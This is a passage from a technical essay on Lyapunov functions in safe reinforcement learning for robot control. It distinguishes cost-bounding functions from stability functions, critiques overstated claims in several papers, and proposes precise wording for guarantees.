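Even an exact proof of stability in mean cost would not establish asymptotic stability, because a system can start near its target and move far away before converging to it. The pendulum with an energy of exactly 2 can do this when its motor is off.

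*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) adds a cost-type inequality, L(x) ≥ c(x) + λE[L(x′)], to the bounds on L and the averaged decrease condition. For λ below 1, this L is an upper bound on a discounted total of c, and it is also meant to prove convergence. The method had the lowest average cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks when compared with seven other methods. However, it sets no budget for c, which measures distance from the goal rather than danger. The paper lists safety as a requirement for future work.

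### Ultimate boundedness for a constraint

Han, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems with Uniformly Ultimate Boundedness Stability*, make the constraint part of the stability claim. They let c measure danger, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and call a state unsafe if c is at least η. They call a system ultimately bounded if, after some number of steps, c stays at or below η. They object that methods like that of Chow and colleagues limit only a cumulative cost and don't ensure that the system returns to safe states, so slight disturbances may cause violations.

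Their theorem uses the same bounds α₁c ≤ L ≤ α₂c, but L needs to fall on average only over unsafe states. Let U(x) be L(x) in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and let N be the last step at which the system has any chance of being unsafe. The condition is that, averaged over steps 1 to N,

E[U(x′) − U(x)] < −α₃E[c(x), counted only in unsafe states].

Summing over the N steps works as it did for the drift inequality. If every run starts where c ≤ b, the expected total of c over all unsafe steps is less than α₂b/α₃, and the expected value of c at any one step is less than α₂b/α₃ + η. For example, if α₂ is 1, α₃ is 0.5, b is 2 and η is 1, the two bounds are 4 and 5. Since c is at least 1 at each unsafe step in this example, the expected number of unsafe steps is also less than 4.

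One function therefore supports both a cost bound and a claim about where the system ends up. The bound limits the expected cost c at each step, whereas a CMDP's budget limits the total cost. The bound is also an average over starting states, because the condition it comes from is averaged over them.

The condition's weakness is that it requires a finite N. If N were infinite, both sides would become long-run averages and the left side would be zero, so the strict inequality would be impossible. The condition can hold only if the system is certain to be safe from some step on, which is what the designer wants to prove. The designer would also need to know N in advance to sample the right steps. If disturbances have no maximum size and can always push the system into an unsafe state, no L satisfies the condition.

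Han and colleagues tested two algorithms based on the theorem in simulations of legged robots, robot arms and a quadrotor. The algorithms earned more reward, kept the robots safer and coped better with external disturbances than both the continuous-control method of Chow and colleagues and constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for CMDPs.

### Separate functions for safety and stability

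Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, use a different function for each claim. For safety, the designer supplies a barrier function h that is nonnegative in safe states, and the policy must satisfy h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) for some η between 0 and 1. If h is nonnegative at the start, it stays nonnegative, so the system is safe at every step. For stability, the Lyapunov function L is the discounted value of the distance from the target, and the policy must satisfy L(x′) ≤ (1 − β)L(x) for some positive β.

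The stability lemma comes from Han and colleagues, so it supports stability in mean cost and has the same limitations. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is not Lyapunov stability, and they try to get a stronger result by requiring L to shrink by a fixed fraction. Their training penalty adds up only violations, so a fall in L at one sampled state can't offset a rise at another. This is much closer to the definition of a stability function than an average over all states. But the algorithm only penalises violations of both conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that either holds everywhere. It also needs a partial model of the system and estimates the rest from data.

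The two conditions can conflict. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its destination, L may decrease only towards the obstacle, while the condition on h prevents the robot from moving that way, so the robot gets stuck. Zhao and colleagues add a backup controller that takes over in such cases and prioritizes safety.

In one of their simulations, five cars follow each other on a straight road. The agent controls the fourth, which should stay between 9 and 10 units behind the third without coming too close to the fifth. Over ten training runs, the method earned more reward and violated the safety constraint far less often than four established methods, including the actor-critic method of Han and colleagues. A version without the Lyapunov stability condition earned less reward, but its violations also dropped quickly to zero. So in this task, the barrier functions account for the safety,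 and the Lyapunov condition improves the tracking.

### Virtual queues

Another method uses a stability function to enforce a limit on the average constraint cost per step. Michael Neely, an electrical engineer, developed it for communication networks, where real queues of data must not grow without limit. To enforce a constraint, the agent keeps an extra number Q, called a virtual queue. It starts at 0 and changes according to

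Q(t + 1) = max( Q(t) + d(xₜ) − a, 0 ),

where a is the average cost allowed per step. Costs add to the queue, and the allowance removes up to a from it at every step. Since Q(t + 1) is at least Q(t) + d(xₜ) − a, adding up n steps gives

total cost over n steps ≤ a × n + Q(n).

If Q(n)/n shrinks to zero, the long-run average cost is at most a in every run, not just on average across runs. Suppose each step on an obstacle costs 1 and a is 0.25. A robot that drives over an obstacle only when Q is 0 raises Q to 0.75, then waits three steps for it to return to 0. Q never exceeds 0.75, so the robot touches at most 0.25n + 0.75 obstacles in n steps.

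In a random system, the function V = Q²/2 shows that the queue is stable. If d and a are between 0 and 1, squaring the update rule gives

E[V after the step] ≤ V + Q × (E[d] − a) + 1/2.

If the agent can always keep the expected cost of the next step at or below a − ε, for some ε > 0, then V satisfies the drift inequality with f = εQ and g = 1/2. The long-run average of Q is therefore at most 1/(2ε). Even with ε = 0, the expected value of Q(n) is at most √n, so after 10,000 steps the expected average cost per step exceeds a by at most 0.01.

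As the queue Q grows, the agent gives the constraint more weight relative to the main objective. At each step, it picks the action that minimises w × (main cost) + Q × (constraint cost), where w is a fixed weight. If conditions vary independently from step to step and the agent's actions don't affect them, the long-run main cost is within 1/(2w) of the best possible, while the bound on the queue grows in proportion to w. A robot's actions affect its next state, so this result doesn't carry over directly to a general CMDP.

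V is a true stability function for the queue here, but the robot can still move anywhere as long as it doesn't touch obstacles too often.

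## What remains of each guarantee when the function is a neural network

The proofs for both kinds of Lyapunov function need the one-step condition to hold in every state. A neural network that learns L or V from finitely many samples usually violates it somewhere, and often nobody knows where or by how much. Small errors in the cost condition add a calculable amount to the cost bound, but an error in a single state can invalidate a claim of convergence.

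### The same error in both conditions

Suppose the cost condition fails by at most δ in each state:

d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) + δ.

This is the drift inequality with f = d and g = δ, so

expected total constraint cost ≤ L(x₀) + δ × (expected duration).

With δ = 0.01 and runs of 200 steps, the errors add 2 to the bound, so a designer who wants to enforce a budget of 5 can guarantee only 7. With discounting, the errors add at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99.

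If the error varies between states, each state adds its own error times the expected number of visits under the new policy, not the baseline policy. An error of 1 in a state that the new policy enters once in a hundred runs adds only 0.01. But if the baseline policy rarely enters a state, the network has little data about it and may underestimate its cost. The new policy may then enter that state in every run because the estimated cost is low, and the same error adds 1.

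Errors in L can also cause a δ up to twice their size, because the condition on a new policy compares the expected next value of L under that policy with the value under the baseline. If the network is wrong by up to 0.05, it may be 0.05 too low for the new policy and 0.05 too high for the baseline. Then δ is 0.1, which adds 20 over 200 steps. If the network is 0.05 too high for every possible next state, the errors cancel.

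For stability, take the halving system x′ = 0.5x with V = x², where V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Suppose a designer can show only that

V(x′) ≤ 0.25V(x) + δ.

With δ = 0.01, V eventually falls to about 0.01/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.0133, so the state ends within about 0.115 of the target. The designer can still claim ultimate boundedness, but not convergence. The bound is looser when V decreases more slowly. If V shrinks by only 1% per step, it can stay at 1 with the same δ, leaving the state at a distance of 1 from the target.

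This bound requires a δ that is valid in every state, and samples may not reveal one. Suppose the system halves its state as before, except between 0.69 and 0.71. The next state rises from 0.345 to 0.7 as x goes from 0.69 to 0.7, then falls to 0.355 as x goes on to 0.71. These dynamics are continuous, and V decreases in every state except 0 and 0.7. But a system that starts at 0.7 stays there, and one that starts at 1.4 or 2.8 reaches 0.7 by halving and stays there too.

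Randomly chosen states will almost never include exactly 0.7, so V would pass the test however many states are sampled. The correct δ for this system is 0.3675, which gives a bound of 0.7 on the final distance. A small disturbance would let the system escape from 0.7, but if every state between 0.699 and 0.701 led to 0.7, the system would return.

The trap can also invalidate a claim about total constraint cost. If the state 0.7 has a constraint cost of 1 per step, a 200-step run from 1.4 accumulates a total of 199. But such a claim applies only to specified starting states, so the trap doesn't matter if none of them leads to it.

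### Approximate cost constraints for continuous actions

The original algorithm for CMDPs chooses among a few actions in each state. A robot's speed and steering can take any value in a range, so the condition on L involves an average over infinitely many actions, in each of infinitely many states. In 2019, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* introduced two approximate ways to enforce this condition. Chow, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in 2020 as *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*.

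Parameter projection restricts how the policy network's weights change in each update. It treats the effect of the weights on the cost condition as linear, which is accurate only for small changes. It also replaces the condition in every state with its average over sampled states, so slack in one state can offset a violation in another. Chow and colleagues show that if ε is the same in every state, the constraint becomes the one used in constrained policy optimisation, a method without a Lyapunov function, and nothing of the state-by-state check remains.

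Action projection corrects each action just before the robot takes it. The policy network proposes an action, and an extra layer replaces it with the closest action a for which

(a − baseline action) × g(x) ≤ ε,

where g(x) is the rate at which the estimated constraint cost changes with the action. This layer works in every state the robot visits, but it relies on a learned g and on another linear approximation.

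For example, suppose 10 units of a discounted budget are unused and γ is 0.99. Then ε is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the baseline action is 0 and g is 2, the layer allows actions up to 0.05. If the true change in cost is 2a + 40a² instead of 2a, an action of 0.05 uses 0.2, twice the allowance. If this happens in every state, δ is 0.1 and the cost bound grows by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the policy may exceed the budget by up to 10 units.

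Chow and colleagues therefore add a safeguard update. When the policy exceeds its budget, the algorithm changes the weights to lower the constraint cost instead of pursuing the main objective. Because this update starts only after the policy has exceeded its budget, it doesn't prevent violations. Chow and colleagues also suggest training with a smaller budget, such as 45 instead of 50. This would guarantee that the policy stays within the original budget if the margin covered the total effect of the errors, but the method provides no bound on those errors.

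The 2019 abstract claims "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" for every policy update but doesn't quantify "near". The 2020 abstract replaces "guaranteeing" with "enforcing", and Chow and colleagues write that the algorithms have no provable safety guarantee because the algorithms don't account for the networks' errors. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also note that the 2019 method can avoid a computationally demanding linear program only by giving up theoretical guarantees. The evidence for these algorithms therefore comes from tests.

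### Tests on simulated and real robots

Chow and colleagues used four simulated tasks with these constraints:

| Task | What has a constraint cost of 1 | Steps per run | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point moving in a circle | Each step outside a strip that reaches 2.5 to either side of the centre | 65 | 7 |
| Point collecting apples | Each bomb it touches | 15 | 4 or 2, depending on the learning algorithm |
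| Four-legged robot collecting apples | Each bomb it touches | At most 500 | 10 or 5, depending on the learning algorithm |

In these tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly settled below the budget. Algorithms without a constraint exceeded it, and the Lagrangian method hovered around it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less.

In a harder navigation task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal outside its field of view, using a laser scanner and no map. The constraint cost was the impact energy of collisions, with a budget of 100, so that the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. In simulation, every method, including the Lyapunov methods, ended training with an average cost above 100. Chow and colleagues blame the networks' errors and the task's randomness, and suggest that the budget may have been too strict. Even so, the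 Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the budget more often than the others. They kept this lead on a larger map with more distant goals, although every method succeeded less often there.

Finally, Chow and colleagues put an action-projection policy on a real robot that weighs 150 kg and can drive at 7 km/h. It attempted 12 tasks five times each in an office, covering 500 metres through narrow corridors and around people. It avoided fixed and moving obstacles but wobbled, which it hadn't done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stayed where it was, which they describe as exactly the safety behaviour they want. Standing still is consistent with a limit on collision energy, but a claim of convergence would require the robot to reach its goal.

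Sixty trips can't rule out rare accidents. If each trip independently had a 5% chance of a serious collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in sixty trips.

### Stability with small pockets of error

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, accept that a learned V will be wrong in places and that an agent with only samples can't certify it as a true Lyapunov function. Their agent has no model of the system and trains V on sampled states, with one penalty wherever V is negative or rises and another if V isn't zero at the target. It also penalises the policy for actions that raise V.

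Instead, they rely on a theorem from *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018). The theorem covers continuous-time systems in a region around the target. V must fall at a rate of more than aV, for some a > 0, except in pockets where it may fall more slowly or rise. If V never rises too fast and each pocket's volume is small enough, a system that starts well inside the region ends up near the target.

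The proof uses a tube drawn around the system's path. Whenever V is rising, a tube of a certain width fits inside the pocket. The tube fills more of the pocket as the system moves, so the system must leave a small pocket before V has risen much.

If the system comes to rest in a pocket, the tube stops growing and the argument fails. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the region contains no equilibrium, and they exclude a small area around the target to satisfy this assumption. Chang and Gao omit the assumption when they restate the theorem, although it rules out traps like the one at 0.7. The maximum size of a pocket also depends on the system's lowest speed in the region and on how sharply its dynamics vary, neither of which is known to an agent without a model.

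In a pendulum test, Chang and Gao's method and the 2020 actor-critic method of Han and colleagues both brought the pole upright without first letting it fall through the bottom, while two standard algorithms let it fall. With a simulated quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, Chang and Gao's method learned to follow a path and the method of Han and colleagues failed. In a driving task, all the methods learned to follow the training path, but Chang and Gao's did better on a new one. Chang and Gao report that sampled maps of V met the theorem's conditions in part of the state space. Without the missing assumption and the limits on pocket size, these maps are evidence of stability but not proof.

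### A probability of stability from a finite sample

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to attach a probability to a sampled check. They use the averaged condition from their 2020 work on stability in mean cost, with the cost c equal to the squared distance from the target, up to a maximum. The designer records M independent runs of T steps and averages

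L(x′) − L(x) + α₃c(x)

over all of them. If this average is at most −ε, for some ε > 0, and T is above a certain minimum, the theorem states that the expected squared distance shrinks to zero with probability at least

1 − exp( −2M × ((ε − 2b₁/T^(1−κ))/b₂)² ).

The constants b₁ and b₂ depend on the bounds for L and c. The constant κ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the distribution of states approaches its long-run form. (Han and colleagues call it γ, but it isn't a discount factor.)

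The probability refers to the choice of sample, not to the share of runs that converge. An unlucky set of runs could make an unstable system look stable, and a 95% guarantee would limit the risk of this error to 5%.

Increasing the number of runs, M, makes the average more reliable, which brings the bound closer to 1. Longer runs reduce the influence of early steps, which may not resemble the system's long-run behaviour, but for a fixed M and ε they can't raise the bound above 1 − exp(−2M(ε/b₂)²).

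However, the theorem's two conditions contradict each other. Over a run, L(x′) − L(x) sums to the last value of L minus the first. Since L and c are never negative and L is at most Lmax, the average is at least −Lmax/T, so it can be at most −ε only if T is at most Lmax/ε. But the theorem's minimum run length is b₁/ε raised to a power above 1, and b₁ is larger than Lmax. No set of runs can meet both conditions, so the theorem as stated doesn't give a probability of stability for any system.

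In their experiment, Han and colleagues balance a pole on a cart, with ε = 0.0001 and 20 runs of 250 steps per update. With these settings, the theorem requires runs of more than 150,000 steps. Even if the 20 runs were unlimited in length, the theorem would guarantee a probability of less than one in a billion.

A valid theorem of this kind would also need fresh runs for the check. Training selects an L and a policy that do well on the training runs, so the average over those runs is too favourable.

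In the tests, the new algorithm brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions, while a standard algorithm, REINFORCE, let the cart drift and the pole oscillate. Han and colleagues compare the movements because, they explain, stability can't be judged from the cumulative cost. Stability is a property of the system's dynamics, and a stable system need not have the lowest total cost. For example, one controller might leave the pole swinging slightly forever, at a cost of 0.01 per step. Another might bring the pole to rest with a large correction at a cost of 1, after which the cost falls by a tenth at every step. Over 250 steps, the first controller's total cost is 2.5 and the second's is about 10.

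### Checking every state after training

A verifier can prove that a trained V decreases in every state of a region, including the states between samples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such program, α,β-CROWN, does this. The program computes guaranteed bounds, over a set of states, on the quantity in the condition being checked, such as V(x′) − V(x). If the bounds prove the condition for the whole set, that set needs no further checking. Otherwise the program splits the set and repeats the calculation for each part.

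The halving system illustrates the idea with cruder bounds than the program's own. For x between 0.1 and 1, V(x′) is at most 0.25 and V(x) is at least 0.01, so these bounds don't prove a decrease. After one split, the part from 0.55 to 1 passes, because V(x′) is still at most 0.25 but V(x) is at least 0.3025. Splitting the lowest remaining part three more times proves the rest. In the system with the trap, any interval containing 0.7 would fail however small it became, so the verifier could not verify the region.

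*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) describes how to use the verifier to find a large region. The designer first freezes the networks, because further training could invalidate the proof, and then tests sublevel sets at different levels. At each level, a fast method looks for a counterexample, and the slower verifier runs only if the fast method finds none.

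*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) relaxes the condition by letting V rise for a few steps, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its present value. The weights must average at least 1, which ensures that at least one of the next M values is lower than the present one.

One construction of V adds a correction to a policy's discounted value function, since the value function alone may not decrease. In one example, the state doubles at every step without control, and the optimal controller stabilises it whenever the discount factor is above 1/3. A one-step condition proves stability only for discount factors above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowers this limit to 0.62, and looking further brings it closer to 1/3.

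Long and colleagues prove the condition for every state in some cases, but for policies that standard algorithms had already trained, they only tested random states. The condition held at all 10,000 states tested for a pendulum and all 1,000,000 for a cart that swings up a pole. They left out a small ball around the target because such policies often settle near the target instead of at it. Even if the condition held everywhere outside the ball, that would show only that the system reaches the ball.

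If 10,000 independent random states all pass, the condition fails in at most 0.03% of states, with 95% confidence. With 1,000,000 states, the bound falls to 0.0003%. Neither bound rules out the trap at 0.7, because it takes up a zero share of the states. For these policies, stability has only been observed in tests.

For three other systems, Long and colleagues trained the controller and V together and then verified them with α,β-CROWN. Here they can claim a proof of convergence from every state in the region, for the equations they gave the verifier. Looking further ahead enlarged the region, as these volumes show:

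| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

Besides longer verification, a larger region has the drawback that the system can leave the sublevel set before it returns and converges, because V may rise for a few steps. If only the sublevel set is free of hazards, the system may therefore still collide with one outside it. The verifier does prove that the system stays in the region it examined, which is larger than the sublevel set, so keeping that whole region free of hazards is enough.

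The quadrotor, with six state variables, is the largest of the three. Long and colleagues say they haven't applied the method to systems such as humanoid robots. They also found it computationally hard to verify a neural policy together with a learned V and learned weights, so they fixed the weights in advance.

Verification could also help with cost claims, since the condition on L is also an inequality over a set of states. Proving that the network violates the condition by at most 0.01 in every state would bound the total cost over 200 steps by L(x₀) + 2. In a random system, the verifier would also have to bound the average of L over possible next states.

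Either proof would apply only to the model. If the model leaves out wheel slip, as the simulator for the office robot apparently did, the proof doesn't cover a robot whose wheels slip.

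## How the two get confused, and how to word the claim correctly

An author who discusses both kinds of Lyapunov function makes an error only by drawing a conclusion that the function in use doesn't support. A survey may well discuss the two together, since they share a name and an inequality. Some authors move from one to the other without mentioning that they prove different things, which can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. A fair criticism therefore has to rest on a paper's exact words.

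### One review, three verdicts

In the 2026 revision of their review, Kushwaha and Biron sort methods by the type of function (Lyapunov, barrier or both) and then by its role in the algorithm, such as a term in the reward or a constraint on the policy. They put the 2018 method of Chow and colleagues in the Lyapunov group. This is correct under their scheme, because the method's function L is called a Lyapunov function and serves as a constraint. They also state the condition for L correctly, including the requirement that its starting value fit within the budget.

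The surrounding text makes the two easy to confuse. The abstract links Lyapunov functions to stability and barrier functions to constraints. The chapter on Lyapunov methods opens with the stability of the controlled system and adds that much work in safe reinforcement learning relies on level sets that attract the system and then hold it. L appears a little later, also called a Lyapunov function, but the text does not say that the earlier description no longer applies. A system can leave a sublevel set of L in a single step, as in the earlier example where L doubles in half of all runs.

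In the review's background chapter, Kushwaha and Biron warn that a limit on expected cost is weaker than a limit that holds at every step, and that many CMDP algorithms don't keep every trajectory inside a safe set. They also define a system as safe if it never enters an unsafe set. Under that definition, a robot that drives over three obstacles per trip with a budget of five has a feasible policy but is not safe. They don't repeat the warning where they describe L.

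Kushwaha and Biron claim too much when they write that Lyapunov and barrier functions "provide theoretical guarantees for the agent to actively avoid unsafe states" during learning. This can't be true of every method they cover, since the constraint-satisfaction function L allows visits to unsafe states as long as their average cost stays within the budget.

The review also classifies the 2018 method in two incompatible ways. One passage puts it in a group that "can enforce hard safety at execution time", meaning that no violation occurs. Another gives it as an example of a soft, Lagrangian method, which only penalises violations. The first description is too strong, because the method limits only an average. The second confuses the method with a competitor, since Chow and colleagues compared theirs against a Lagrangian method, which exceeded the budget on grids where theirs did not. This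 matters to anyone choosing a method, because the review later attributes slow learning to oscillating multipliers, and the 2018 method doesn't learn a multiplier.

### Papers that leave the difference unstated

Satija and colleagues introduce Lyapunov functions in two sentences about control theory, one on stability and one on the energy a system continually loses. They then write that Chow and colleagues construct "the Lyapunov functions" to guarantee "global safety" through local constraints. "Safety" now refers to a cost budget, and the function is unrelated to lost energy, but the paragraph reads as if the subject hadn't changed.

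*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) covers both uses in more detail, describing equilibria and regions of attraction and then presenting the CMDP method as an extension of the same concept. It also explains that functions with the required stability properties are hard to design, and that Chow and colleagues proposed a linear program to solve this problem. A reader could easily conclude that the linear program produces stability functions.

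Chow and colleagues had made a similar comparison but specified that their functions were for CMDP constraints. The comparison makes their method look slightly more impressive than it is, because finding L is easier than finding V. A feasible policy's expected remaining cost is already a valid L, and the linear program only distributes the unused budget. A designer who wants a V has no such starting point, and no V exists if the system is unstable.

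In an appendix on the CMDP method, Mhamed and Gu avoid the confusion in one line by stating that a Lyapunov function "is an upper bound on the expected cumulative cost". Given that description, readers are unlikely to expect a proof of convergence.

They are less careful in their main text, where they cite Perkins and Barto together with Chow and colleagues as users of one "Lyapunov approach" and object that this approach needs an initial feasible policy. Perkins and Barto don't need such a policy, but they do need controllers that lower V.

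Mhamed and Gu also give the title "Stability Analysis" to a theorem that the best policy under their modified reward keeps every run within its cost limit with probability 1. This constraint guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average, but it does not concern equilibria. In their abstract, "instability" instead means that a multiplier fluctuates during training. When a paper reports better stability, the reader has to check whether the controlled system or the learning process became steadier.

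### Two stability claims that go too far

The papers discussed so far keep L and V apart in their mathematics. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) combines them. It studies CMDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, where a policy must satisfy its constraint under every plausible model. One version constrains the fall in V, requiring the expected total of V(x) − V(x′) over a run to be at least β under the worst plausible model. The paper concludes that its algorithm converges to a policy that is stable if β is 0 and asymptotically stable if β is positive.

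This doesn't follow, because V can fall in total without falling at every step. Without discounting, the intermediate values of V cancel, so the constraint only compares V at the start and end of the run. Suppose V is 1 at the start, drops to 0.5 in the first step and stays there. The total fall is 0.5, with or without discounting, so the constraint holds for β = 0.4, but the system never converges to the target. If the states closer to the target all move outwards until V reaches 0.5, the target isn't even stable. To prove stability, Russel and colleagues would have to require V to fall in every state around the target.

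Russel and colleagues also propose adding the decrease in V to the reward, a technique called reward shaping. One purpose they list is to guarantee Lyapunov stability. But one of their theorems states that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, so if none of the original optimal policies is stable, the extra reward can't make a stable policy optimal. The theorem doesn't rule out faster learning, another purpose they list.

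Kushwaha and Biron (2026) clearly separated the two lines of research in *LC-SAC*, a year after their review first appeared. In the introduction, they write that some methods build a Lyapunov function from constraint costs, while others "target stability more directly". LC-SAC, short for Lyapunov-constrained soft actor-critic, is of the second type. Its constraint is that V must not rise, and it has no separate constraint cost.

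The algorithm converts the state into a longer list of numbers whose changes are closer to linear, then fits a linear model to recorded data. It derives a quadratic V from this model. During training, it uses the model to predict the next state for each state in a sampled batch, and penalises the policy for predicted rises in V, averaged over the worst quarter of the batch. Kushwaha and Biron call this a hard constraint, although their review counts Lagrangian penalties as soft.

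They acknowledge that their stability result applies to the model and would need further analysis to cover the real system. But even for the model, they claim too much when they write that a V that never rises implies asymptotic stability. If the state never changes, V never rises, yet the system never converges to the equilibrium. The background chapter of their review correctly says that when V merely doesn't rise, proving asymptotic stability typically requires a further argument, such as LaSalle's theorem.

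The model itself is also more stable than the data suggest. For a pole on a cart, the fitted model's state would grow by a factor of 1.31 per step in its least stable direction without control. Kushwaha and Biron divide the model's matrix by this factor because otherwise they could not compute V. In one dimension, this turns x′ = 1.31x into x′ = x. With V = x², a policy that does nothing then passes the check because V stays constant, although V would rise by 72% per step under the fitted model. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of stability, even for the fitted model.

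The experiments mainly measure reward. Over five training runs on the cart and pole, the standard algorithm averaged 106 and the new method 110, and both varied widely between runs. A variant that averages the penalty over the whole batch scored 132 and barely varied. Kushwaha and Biron also tested reward shaping with the same V, which did about as well as that variant on the cart and pole. On tasks with a simulated quadrotor, however, its reward was 46% to 94% lower than the standard algorithm's, which is reason to doubt that reward shaping reliably improves even the learning process.

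### Why the functions share a name

There are good reasons to call both functions Lyapunov functions. Both satisfy a drift inequality, and both use a condition on single steps to support a conclusion about the whole run. Satija and colleagues describe the CMDP method as global safety from local constraints, which would fit V just as well if "safety" meant stability. Probabilists also used the name for a wide range of drift conditions long before 2018, including conditions that bound costs.

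The algorithms are also similar. In the introduction to *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron note that methods in both lines of research replace an ordinary policy update with one that preserves the inequality. The update may project the policy's weights onto an allowed set, correct individual actions, or solve a constrained optimisation problem. A programmer could use much of the same code with either function.

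The shared name can mislead readers because they use it to guess what the theorem proves. A control engineer who sees "Lyapunov" expects a statement about an equilibrium and may not look for the cost budget. Hordijk's word "superharmonic" would avoid this, but few people in reinforcement learning would recognise it or search for it. A simpler remedy is to write "cost-bounding Lyapunov function" at the first mention, which keeps the link to the literature and makes clear what kind of theorem to expect.

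### Four faulty inferences

The inference in "The policy stays within its budget, so the system is stable" is invalid, because a robot can meet its budget by moving back and forth over clear ground forever, and with discounting even a diverging system can meet one. A correct version would be "The policy's expected total constraint cost is at most 5 per run. We make no claim that the robot reaches its destination." Authors who also want to claim that the system eventually stays in its target should state that this requires undiscounted costs and a minimum cost for every step outside the target.

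A stable controller can still violate a constraint. Kushwaha and Biron come close to overlooking this when they write that, in automated insulin delivery, safe reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions guarantees that blood glucose stays within a safe range. A stability function alone proves only that glucose returns to its target level, and it could pass through a dangerous level on the way. The study they cite may rule this out, but they don't say how in that sentence. With the missing premise, the claim would read: "From every state where V is at most c, blood glucose converges to its target level. All states where V is at most c have glucose levels within the safe range, so glucose never leaves that range." If meals or measurement errors act as random disturbances, the claim also needs a probability.

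A bound on expected cost does not make every run safe, but it is easy to write as if it did, even after defining the constraint correctly. In a grid-world test by Satija and colleagues, each pit costs 10 and the budget is 20. They write that the agent "can pass at most two pits", although their constraint limits only the average. The abstract of *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* describes safe policies as those that "do not take the agent to undesirable situations", but then formulates the problem as a CMDP, whose budget allows such situations. A correct sentence for the grid world would be: "The agent passes through at most two pits per run on average, so at most 10% of runs can include 20 pits or more." The second half follows from Markov's inequality and gives readers some idea of how bad single runs can be.

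The claim "The agent is safe during training" has two meanings, and neither implies the other. For Chow and colleagues, it means that every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the budget, which still allows accidents in every batch of runs. For Berkenkamp and colleagues, it means that exploration never takes the system out of the region of attraction, whatever costs it incurs inside. Two correct versions are "Every policy used in training has an expected constraint cost of at most 5 per run" and "With probability at least 0.95, the pendulum never leaves its region of attraction during training."

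The phrase can also hide violations early in training. Satija and colleagues conclude that their method maintains safety throughout training, but add that it exceeded the limit very early on in some tasks. They started from a random policy, whereas their theorem requires a feasible one and allows each update to change the policy only very slightly. On their grid, where runs last up to 200 steps, the action probabilities in any state may shift by at most 0.000025 in total per update, even if the current policy never enters a pit. A more accurate claim would be: "Apart from an early phase, the average cost in our tests stayed mostly within the limit."

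### A template for the claim

A complete claim covers the six points in this table:

| | Claim based on L | Claim based on V |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A cost-bounding function for a named policy or set of policies | A stability function for a named policy or set of policies |
| Budget or target | The constraint cost, its budget and any discount factor | The target, and whether the system reaches it, stays near it or converges to it |
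| Starting states | One state, or an average over several | Usually all states where V is at most c |
| Probability | An average over runs, or a limit on the share of bad runs | Certain, with probability 1, or only if a learned model is correct |
| Premises | For example, a feasible baseline and known transition probabilities | For example, continuous dynamics and a fall in V in every state of the region except the target |
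| Only tested | Whatever rests on sampled states or trial runs | The same |

In a paper, these points fit into a few sentences:

The claim can be worded as follows, with the brackets filled in: "[Function] satisfies its one-step condition in every state of [set]. Therefore, if [premises] hold, the policy starting from [starting states] [stays within its budget, reaches its target, stays near its target, or converges to its target] [with a stated probability or on average]. We tested but did not prove [the rest]."

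The result for the grid world of Chow and colleagues could be worded like this: "Using a cost-bounding Lyapunov function, we prove that under every policy from safe policy iteration, the agent starting in the given corner hits an undiscounted average of at most 5 obstacles per run. The proof requires a feasible first policy, exact transition probabilities and runs of at most 200 steps. The agent may hit more than 5 obstacles in a single run. With neural networks, we only observed in tests that policies stayed within the limit once the algorithm had found a first safe one."

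For the pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the claim could read: "We use a stability Lyapunov function V to show that if the pendulum starts in a state where V is at most c, it stays in that set of states and converges to upright. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that the learned model's error intervals are correct everywhere. The guarantee also requires known limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy vary, and an initial policy that already stabilizes the pendulum near upright. Our experiment used narrower intervals than the theorem requires, so we checked the region only by comparing it with the true region of attraction in simulation."

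If a paper proves nothing about the real system, its claim should begin with the tests. For *LC-SAC*, an accurate version would be: "We tested policies on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. We trained them with a penalty on rises in a candidate stability function V, as predicted by a linear model that we had scaled down where it was unstable. We did not prove that the simulated systems converge from any set of starting states."
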